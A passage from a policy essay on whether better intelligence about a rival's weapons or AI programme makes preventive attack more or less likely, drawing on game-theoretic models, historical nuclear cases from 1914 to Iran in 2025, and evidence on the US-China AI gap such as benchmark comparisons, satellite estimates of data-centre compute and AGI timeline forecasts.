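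The benefits also depend on the builder having a choice. *Intelligence on Weapons*, an unfinished draft by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2016), takes it as given whether the rival is close to a bomb. If inspection is too humiliating for the rival to accept and too expensive for the observer to buy, very accurate intelligence can make an attack the rational response to a report of a bomb, because it removes the doubt that a weaker report would leave. When the builder does have a choice, highly reliable intelligence should make such reports rare, and the observer has more reason to suspect an error when one arrives.

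### When the rival can blind the observer

A rival may be able to corrupt what the observer sees. In *Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2024), the builder may have a technology that makes the observer's report as uninformative as a coin toss. The builder knows whether it has the technology, but the observer knows only the probability that it does, and the builder knows that probability too. There are no inspections. A builder with the technology uses it only when making a bomb, because a builder that isn't making one wants the observer's report to be accurate.

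As the observer becomes more convinced that its rival can blind it, the observer becomes more willing to attack and the rival less willing to build, though over some ranges of this belief nothing changes. This leads to more mistaken attacks and leaves neither side better off on average.

The payoffs from the bomb example show how large the effect can be. If the observer puts the chance that the rival can blind it below about 19%, it attacks on 95% of reports of a bomb and never on a report of no bomb. Between 19% and 67%, it attacks on every report of a bomb and still never on a report of no bomb. Above 67%, it attacks on every report of a bomb and on 78% of reports of no bomb. These figures come from the formulas in Ma and colleagues, with the accuracy of undisturbed intelligence held at 90% throughout.

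Both sides would therefore gain if the builder could convincingly give up the technology. It can't, because a builder does at least as well with the technology as without it, whatever the observer believes. If the observer became sure the technology was gone, the builder would want it back.

Ma and colleagues show that this result, too, depends on the builder knowing what the observer believes. When the observer's suspicion is private, a suspicious observer can do better than a trusting one. In their example, an observer that puts the chance of disruption at 90% has an average payoff of 0.735, compared with 0.611 for one that puts it at 10%.

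### A rival that would build anyway

Stopping AI development means giving up profits, tax revenue, medical research and much else, whereas cancelling a nuclear weapons programme saves money. The threat of attack therefore has to outweigh far more to deter an AI programme. In the first example, where building cost the rival 10, a detection rate above 50% was enough to deter it. If the programme instead earned a profit of 22 before any attack, the rate would have to exceed 90%. With a profit above 30, the programme would be worth starting even if an attack were certain.

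Better intelligence cannot deter such a programme. The shift in power is then effectively fixed, even though people are choosing to bring it about, and the observer can mainly use a more accurate forecast to decide whether and when to attack. Companies also make many of the decisions, and they have less reason than a government to weigh the risk of war. A government that wanted to reassure its rival would first have to restrain its own companies.

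When every large economy is developing AI openly, an intelligence service needs to know how close a rival is to a dangerous lead, not whether it is building AI. Bas and Coe's model fits this situation better than models in which detection deters building, and in their model better monitoring generally makes war more likely. But it assumes that the second stage is clearly defined and that everybody notices success. Bas and Coe could classify several nuclear programmes as early-stage because none had finished a suitable reactor. AI has no agreed equivalent, and it is also hard to observe what a laboratory has achieved.

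AI companies hide their models and methods from competitors and thieves, and a foreign government may be unable to tell this commercial secrecy from an attempt to hide a bid for dominance. In Ma and colleagues' model, such suspicion makes an attack more likely but also discourages building. If commercial developers would build anyway, suspicion raises the risk of attack without that benefit.

An attack could be less attractive when AI development is widespread. Jelnov and colleagues assume that the observer can destroy the bomb or the facilities that would produce it. An attack on one AI company would leave others working, and the damaged company might rebuild. Suppose that an attack in the first example removed only 30% of the danger. It would reduce the observer's losses from the danger by 18 on average but cause a loss of 20, so the observer would not attack even with a complete view of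 the programme. A clearer view would then have no attacks to prevent, and it would not prevent the build-up either, since the rival would have no attack to fear.

Deterrence might still work if a government that would never give up AI were willing to give up one especially threatening project, such as a secret military effort to automate AI research as fast as possible. If its rival could reliably see such a project and could stop it without unacceptable harm to itself, Debs and Monteiro's argument would apply to that project. The government would also have to be able to abandon the project and keep most of AI's commercial benefits. If ordinary commercial progress is enough to produce a decisive lead, there is no separate project to abandon.

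## What did states do when they foresaw a rival's weapon or build-up?

Real leaders have never had forecasts as clear-cut as those in the models. Six cases show some of what they did with the forecasts they had: Germany facing Russian rearmament in 1914, the United States before the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the first Chinese one in 1964, Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme since June 2025. Four of the six ended in an attack, but that should not be taken as the usual rate, because cases that end in attacks are more likely to become famous. Governments have foreseen many other weapons without attacking.

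### Germany and the Russian army in 1914

In 1914, German generals expected Russia to finish enlarging its army by about 1917, the target date of a plan called the Great Programme. Russia was also building railways to bring troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia was ready to fight, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened that plan. According to a later account by the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. Moltke thought Germany would then be too weak to cope, so it should fight a preventive war while it still had some chance of winning.

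Moltke believed the forecast, but he had wanted war even without it. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, before Russia had adopted the programme, he thought that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better.

In July 1914 Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia even at the risk of war with Russia, and by early August it was fighting both Russia and France. Historians still disagree about Germany's motives. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders used the crisis to start a war they wanted, while Christopher Clark spreads responsibility across several governments. Fearon's more modest claim, that Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, does not depend on which of them is right.

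The war interrupted Russia's rearmament, so nobody can say whether the forecast was right. Russia's heavy defeats by Germany in 1914 and 1915 suggest that the generals overestimated the threat, though those defeats came before the rearmament was due to be complete.

### The first Soviet bomb

Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became "more precise but less accurate" as analysts worked on them. In October 1946 the CIA's analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and warned that long-range estimates of Soviet production were educated guesswork at best. In July 1948 the agency's director told President Truman, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that mid-1950 was a remotely possible date for the bomb and mid-1953 the most probable.

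The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, US analysts had repeated their estimate that it would have one in mid-1953. Burr (2009) notes that they gave the same estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

The mistake came mostly from analysts' assumption, based on prewar geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore to move quickly. But a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. The entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The shipments implied that Soviet factories could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the estimated ore reserves allowed. The analysts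 still kept their reserve estimates, and in June 1947 they gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a first Soviet bomb. The actual date was earlier.

American leaders did not attack. Bas and Coe plausibly suggest that the late forecast made these leaders feel they had time, but there were other reasons for restraint. Throughout these years, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. The political scientist Fuhrmann records in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some influential Americans called for preventive strikes in the 1950s and the government still held back, although by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

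The surprise did not lead to an attack, but Burr says it helped prompt NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for huge military spending. The bomb also made Stalin more confident when he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South.

### China's programme before 1964

American analysts forecast China's first bomb more accurately, but they got the date wrong. They also expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

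| Estimate written | Forecast of the first bomb or test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 | August 1949 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | August 1949 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| December 1960 | Chinese test most probably in 1963 | October 1964 |
| 1962 | Possible in early 1963, but probably after 1963, perhaps by several years | October 1964 |
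| July 1963 | Possible by early 1964 | October 1964 |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 | 16 October 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | At any time, and within six to eight months | The next day |

The US Air Force dissented in 1962, expecting a test in 1963 or 1964, and was right.

The prospect of a nuclear-armed China alarmed President Kennedy, who wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed such discussions as talk. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials began contingency planning for air attacks, discussed commando raids with Taiwan's government, and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, which Soviet leaders refused. During Kennedy's first two years, no one in the government prepared a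 comprehensive analysis of what a nuclear-armed China would mean for the United States.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, forecast the effects of a Chinese bomb in 1963. He concluded that China would behave cautiously and that the bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia. In April 1964 he used this forecast to assess the case for attacking China's nuclear facilities. A strike might miss important facilities, China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, much of the world would blame the United States, and China would probably build the bomb anyway. He thought the danger from a Chinese bomb did not justify those risks.

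Johnson was right to worry about missed facilities. He thought the Lanzhou enrichment plant was unfinished and perhaps could not be finished, but it had already produced the first weapons-grade uranium in January. He also thought saboteurs from Taiwan could perhaps destroy the site at Baotou, where analysts had found a reactor. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou, the source of the bomb's uranium, untouched.

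On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided to let China's nuclear test happen rather than attack without provocation, and he agreed the same day. Ten days later Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again, but the ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either superpower. By the end of the month American officials expected a test at any moment, and they told the press so on 29 September, but they didn't reconsider an attack.

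So interest in an attack declined even as the forecast of the date improved. The forecast of what China would do with the bomb had changed. Robert Johnson shouldn't get too much credit for this, since the president was also facing an election and trying to keep China out of the Vietnam War, and is known to have received only a condensed summary of Johnson's thinking. But as Burr (2014) points out in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, the officials who expected a cautious China turned out to be better forecasters than the alarmists. One Pentagon office had warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, who felt far more exposed, demanded an attack after the test.

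In 1965, US naval intelligence predicted that China would have submarine-launched missiles within a few years. Based on that forecast, navy officials proposed sinking the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage, which could have started a fight. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

The Soviet Union reconsidered using force after border fighting with China in 1969. A KGB officer asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The research organisation CNA interprets the Soviet hints of a strike as an attempt to force China into border talks. China had already had the bomb for five years, so fear of losing a nuclear monopoly cannot explain the timing.

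### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

Before the Osirak raid, Israel had only a vague forecast of when Iraq would have a bomb, but it knew exactly when an attack would stop being acceptable. France had supplied the reactor, and Israeli leaders expected it to start operating between July and September 1981. Bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election on 30 June, and he doubted that his opponent would order the raid.

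Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Begin was certain of the danger, and said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had both opposed the raid, so he was more confident than they were.

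People still disagree about whether he was right. Osirak was a civilian reactor under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which should have made it hard to use for weapons. Dan Reiter and Richard Betts, in articles cited in Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom*, doubt that the raid was as successful as people often assume. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied the Iraqi side, argues that Iraq's pursuit of a bomb was drifting before the raid and became a determined, secret programme afterwards. The raid's defenders reply that Iraq lost its route to plutonium and still had no bomb ten years later.

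A raid can destroy one route to a bomb and also make the target want a bomb more, so both claims can be true. The evidence that Iraq turned to secrecy is strong. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped bombing partly because the United States didn't know where they were or that they existed. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is harder to judge, since nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor.

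American analysts had missed so much before 1991 that they were wary of underestimating Iraq again, and this influenced their next forecast. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon before 2010, most likely between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it obtained nuclear material from abroad. They had high confidence that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing but only moderate confidence in the timetable. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement, and in March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived programme.

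The United States invaded Iraq anyway that month. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts this kind of mistaken attack, on a state that is suspected of building a bomb but is not building one.

The estimate probably did not cause the decision, because senators asked for it in September 2002, when the administration was already pressing for authority to use force. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees a wider pattern of forecasts following policy. American warnings about North Korea, for instance, became more ominous as policy became more hostile. If forecasts do follow policy, a confident forecast before an attack may result from the decision to attack.

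### Iran since June 2025

Iran had been a possible target for well over a decade. By 2025 outsiders knew a great deal about its capabilities but disagreed about its intentions. The IAEA reported in May that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly nine or ten bombs if enriched further, which would take weeks. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that American agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed it could have one within a year, perhaps within months.

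Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment, and on 22 June American forces struck the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

The opportunity to attack Iran had changed more than the forecast had. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and had badly weakened its ally Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets were supposed to deter an Israeli strike. Fuhrmann had observed years earlier that Iran, unlike Iraq in 1981, had many sites an attacker would need to destroy. The United States could reach the deeply buried ones, and its decision to join made the attack more likely to succeed.

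The strikes made later forecasts harder. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second, wider campaign whose aims went beyond the nuclear programme, and the Iranian drone attacks on data centres came the next day. As in Iraq, nobody can now test Netanyahu's forecast, because nobody can find out what Iran would have done if left alone.

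### The weapons that nobody bombed

Writing before the attacks on Iran, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state had targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Many of these cases came during wars that had started for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway or the Iraqi bombing of the Bushehr power plant in the 1980s. A state already at war has far less to lose by bombing a reactor. Fuhrmann describes only two raids as coming out of the blue, Israel's attacks on Osirak in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007.

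Against those two stand at least seven pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other's programme before it had nuclear weapons, and did not:

- Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967.
- The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant in the 1970s.
- India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s. Indira Gandhi once approved a strike and called it off at the last minute.
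- Pakistan considered attacking Indian installations in 1984.
- South Korea considered raiding North Korea's Yongbyon site in 1991.
- The United States considered attacking North Korea in 1994.
- The United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s.

The list leaves out every programme that did not alarm another state enough for it to plan an attack. Britain, France and Australia all explored or built nuclear weapons without facing a strike. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann suggests this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

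In 1994 the United States feared North Korea's nuclear programme but did not attack. William Perry, the defence secretary, recalled being "prepared to risk a war" to stop it. But a war looked likely to bring very heavy military losses, and a deal paused the crisis for some years. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006.

The Syrian reactor is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because two leaders with largely the same evidence made different choices. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy. But his agencies were sure that the building was a reactor and much less sure that it was part of a weapons programme, and he expected severe political consequences from an unannounced attack. He declined, and Israel destroyed the reactor that September.

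### Which programmes attract an attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Consideration counted as serious if, for example, a leader authorised an attack that never happened or asked another country to join one. They found that attacks and plans for attacks were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

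Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated the effect of past violence at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If past violence made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about once in 200 tries. A team that reran the original code and data in 2020 got the same result, which checked the calculation but did not test the finding on new cases.

More surprisingly, they found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred states. This is hard to reconcile with the individual histories. In his own survey, Fuhrmann attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the likely military consequences, and India's restraint partly to fear of condemnation. One possible explanation is that the data set includes plans as well as attacks. Leaders risk little by discussing an attack, so the danger of retaliation may deter them from ordering one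 much more than from considering it.

Sobek, Foster and Robison find that the risk of conflict rises as a state gets closer to having a nuclear weapon. This fits the idea that rivals have a reason to attack before their chance to stop the weapon runs out, as do the 22 episodes that Bas and Coe examined.

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, presents a model in which a small expected shift in power is enough to make a dominant state attack a weak one, while war between near-equals requires a large shift. In Fearon's formula, the shift needed to cause a war does not depend on how strong the two sides are at the start. Schub gets a different result by assuming that states lose less when they fight weak opponents and that leaders dislike gambling on an uncertain result.

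In an earlier poster version of the study, Schub examined 113 episodes in which a state had a rival with a nuclear programme, along with 16 other large shifts in power between major states. When the two sides were about as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq, the chance of preventive conflict was about 16%. When they were as unequal as the United States and Iraq, it rose by an average of 21 percentage points, to about 37%. Schub takes this as mildly good news about the United States and China, whose power is much closer to equal.

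Inequality can't be the whole explanation, though. The United States was far stronger than China in 1964 and did nothing. Its long confrontation with Iraq also had other causes, and statistical controls can account for only some of them.

### How good are nuclear estimates?

Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what later became known. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while West and East German estimates were wrong half the time. When analysts were wrong, they usually underestimated a programme's progress. Since the 1960s such errors had been ten times as common as overestimates, though Iraq in 2003 was a major exception.

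By contrast, Montgomery found that the United States overestimated the capabilities of nine of the 16 countries it suspected of seeking nuclear weapons between the 1940s and the 1990s. The two results differ partly because Bollfrass scores individual estimates, many of which may have been easy, while Montgomery scores whole countries, and only those already under suspicion. Montgomery's group is more relevant to a government considering an attack, because a government would only plan to attack a country it suspected.

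Even good long-range forecasts often get the timing wrong. US intelligence predicted the general course of North Korea's nuclear programme for decades, but WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides* describes how the agencies missed its rapid progress in 2017. President Trump had reportedly heard that he had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city.

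Bollfrass also found that assessments were worse for larger and more complex programmes, and that collecting more information did not seem to make up for it. Inspections helped, because even inspectors who only checked the accounts of declared sites made secret work harder to hide.

### What separated attack from inaction?

The table below compares ten decisions. The entries on danger and cost are judgements about what leaders believed at the time.

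| Decision | How narrow was the forecast date? | Danger, as leaders saw it | Did force look workable at a bearable cost? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Two or three years | Grave | Barely, and less so each year | Yes |
| US and the Soviet Union, to 1949 | Several years, and wrong | Serious but distant | Doubtful | No |
| Kennedy and China, 1963 | About a year | Grave | Only with Soviet help | No |
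| Johnson and China, 1964 | Weeks or months | Moderate | No | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Vague for a bomb, months for the reactor | Existential | Yes | Yes |
| US and North Korea, 1994 | Uncertain | Grave | No | No |
| US and Iraq, 2003 | Several years, and wrong | Grave | Yes | Yes |
| US and Syria, 2007 | Reactor not yet operating, no date for a bomb | Moderate | Militarily yes, politically no | No |
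| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Reactor not yet operating, no date for a bomb | Grave | Yes | Yes |
| Israel, the US and Iran, 2025 | Weeks for material, disputed for a weapon | Existential for Israel | Yes | Yes |

How precisely a state could date a rival's weapon explains the least about whether it attacked. American officials had their narrowest forecast in the autumn of 1964, when they decided to do nothing, and the forecasts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq were among the widest. Knowing precisely when the last good moment to attack would come mattered more, because it hurried Begin and Moltke, who already wanted to act. Begin could name the season in which Osirak would become too dangerous to bomb, and Moltke could count the years until his war plan would fail.

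Alarm is a better explanation, since every attacker was badly frightened or claimed to be. But Kennedy and Perry, who did not attack, were frightened too. They lacked an opportunity for an attack that looked likely to work without starting a larger war. Alarm and opportunity together fit all ten rows, if Germany's poor and shrinking chances count as an opportunity.

Leaders' beliefs help explain the alarm. Bush and Olmert disagreed about the same reactor, Begin overruled his intelligence chiefs, and Trump rejected the assessment of his director of national intelligence. In each case, they disagreed more about whether the rival wanted a weapon or what it would do with one than about when the weapon would be ready, so a better forecast of the date would not have settled the disagreement.

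The table supports only weak conclusions because it has just ten cases, and they are not independent. Israel was an attacker in three of the five attacks, and two of the five were on Iraq. Anyone filling in the table already knows who attacked, and so may be inclined to find grave fears in the leaders who did and doubts in those who did not. Leaders also exaggerate their fears in public to justify an attack, and later in their memoirs.

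No government in these cases had both a precise, accurate and alarming forecast and a workable way to attack. The United States might have been in that position in 1948 if its analysts had believed the evidence from the calcium shipments. It had nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had none and was about a year from its first test.

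## How well can a rival's AI lead be predicted?

An intelligence service that watches a rival's AI programme has more evidence than the CIA had in 1948. It can test the rival's models as soon as they go on sale, photograph its data centres from space and read its researchers' papers. But these sources mostly show where the rival was a few months ago. A government considering an attack needs to forecast when the rival will reach a threshold such as AGI, how far ahead it will be then, and whether its lead will give it decisive power.

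The size of the lead is the easiest to check, because analysts can at least measure today's gap.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Analysts usually measure the gap in months, by how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that American companies have made every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*. A month later, Dan Wang, a writer on China, put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

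Estimates for a single model can differ much more. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) judged it to be about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's published results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that no company could have practised on, but CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race.

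The choice of tests explains the disagreement. V4 Pro scored 90% on hard science questions and 97% on competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% and 100%. The gap was wider on an unpublished programming test, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and on a cybersecurity test, where they scored 32% and 71%. CAISI combined such scores using a method borrowed from school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance.

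Some analysts give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that it was around 3% by October. Such percentages can shrink simply because the leading models are nearing the maximum score.

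They can also hide large differences in the skills that most worry a defence ministry. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). British and American government testers then scored it 32.2% for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

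Even with perfect tests, the lead in months would depend on how it is defined. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in September, and the best American model scored 148 in January and 154 in May. The gap is eight months if measured from the January model and four if measured from the May model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the gap between the lines.

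### Earlier forecasts of the gap

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a US government commission on AI, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. By December he thought China had caught up remarkably within six months. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

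Much of the shock was about cost. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took less than $6 million of chip time, not counting research, staff and earlier experiments. That figure had been public for a month before investors panicked. As with the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld, the evidence was available before most people changed their estimates.

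A forecaster who had always predicted a seven-month gap since 2023 would never have been off by more than seven months on Epoch's index, a smaller error than in Schmidt's first estimate. But commentators tend to react to the latest release. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts in July 2026 thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks". By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

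Some evidence also suggests a real trend. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In cybersecurity, the gap was still six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

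### Counting chips from space

Computing power is easier to forecast than model quality, because data centres take a long time to build and need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated how much heat the site's cooling units could remove, and from that how much power its computers could use. They excluded one zone because its buildings, though nearly identical to the others, had too little cooling for modern AI chips.

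That left four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that three were running, based on water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to calculate that these three held about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

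The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's current capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the top of that range in early 2028. The uncertainty about its current capacity is therefore equivalent to more than a year of expected growth. Even at the top of the range, though, Horinger would be much smaller than Colossus 2.

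Estimates for the two countries as a whole also show a large American advantage. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. China's main advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) describe how its vast new supply could help it narrow the gap in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

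Some of these forecasts would hold even after a big surprise. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the specialised memory it needs as China could supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A change in American policy would matter far more, so American officials who forecast China's computing power are partly forecasting their own government's decisions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

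It is also unclear how much a lead in chips adds to a lead in models. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, a seven-month lead would grow to about eighteen months within a year, measured at the Chinese company's pace. The lead has not yet grown like that, even though Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On the British figures, the gap has narrowed since. Distillation, published research and more efficient methods may have let Chinese companies keep up. If they lost access to these, the past average lead of seven months would be a poor guide to future leads.

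### What outsiders cannot see

Chinese companies rent many of their chips abroad. Remote access to foreign data centres gives China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and could give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is about twelve times Epoch's estimate for Horinger, and satellite images of China would not show these chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses such computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Even an exact count of the chips would not show whether they were being used to train a new model or to answer questions for the public.

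CAISI's comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Parrack notes that safety concerns led OpenAI to cancel a release in September 2026. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true American lead is larger than the measured one. Chinese intelligence might suspect this but be unable to tell how much larger the lead is.

Algorithms are even harder to track, because a new training method needs no new building and a spy can copy it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can absorb most of it overnight by stealing models or research secrets. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who used to run safety work at what is now CAISI, worries that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Forecasting how long a lead will last therefore partly means predicting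 how well a few companies will guard their computers.

How much AI speeds up AI research may be the most important thing to measure, because it would show whether an intelligence explosion was starting. Two leading companies gave different accounts of this in 2026. Anthropic estimated in a September post that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

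The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic measured how much of the work AI led, using ratings from its own models, while Google DeepMind looked at how fast its models improved. AI could lead a quarter of a company's research without speeding it up much if the slow part is waiting for experiments to run. But Google DeepMind's message had changed by November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

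A foreign intelligence service has to answer the same question without access to the companies' records. Outside tests help less than they used to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the independent evaluator METR, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. CNAS recommends that the US government develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. These gaps in monitoring are also the basis of a common objection to MAIM, which requires states to notice a bid for dominance in time.

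### When will anyone reach the threshold?

Experts disagree much more about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive than about today's gap. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviews Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo also thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

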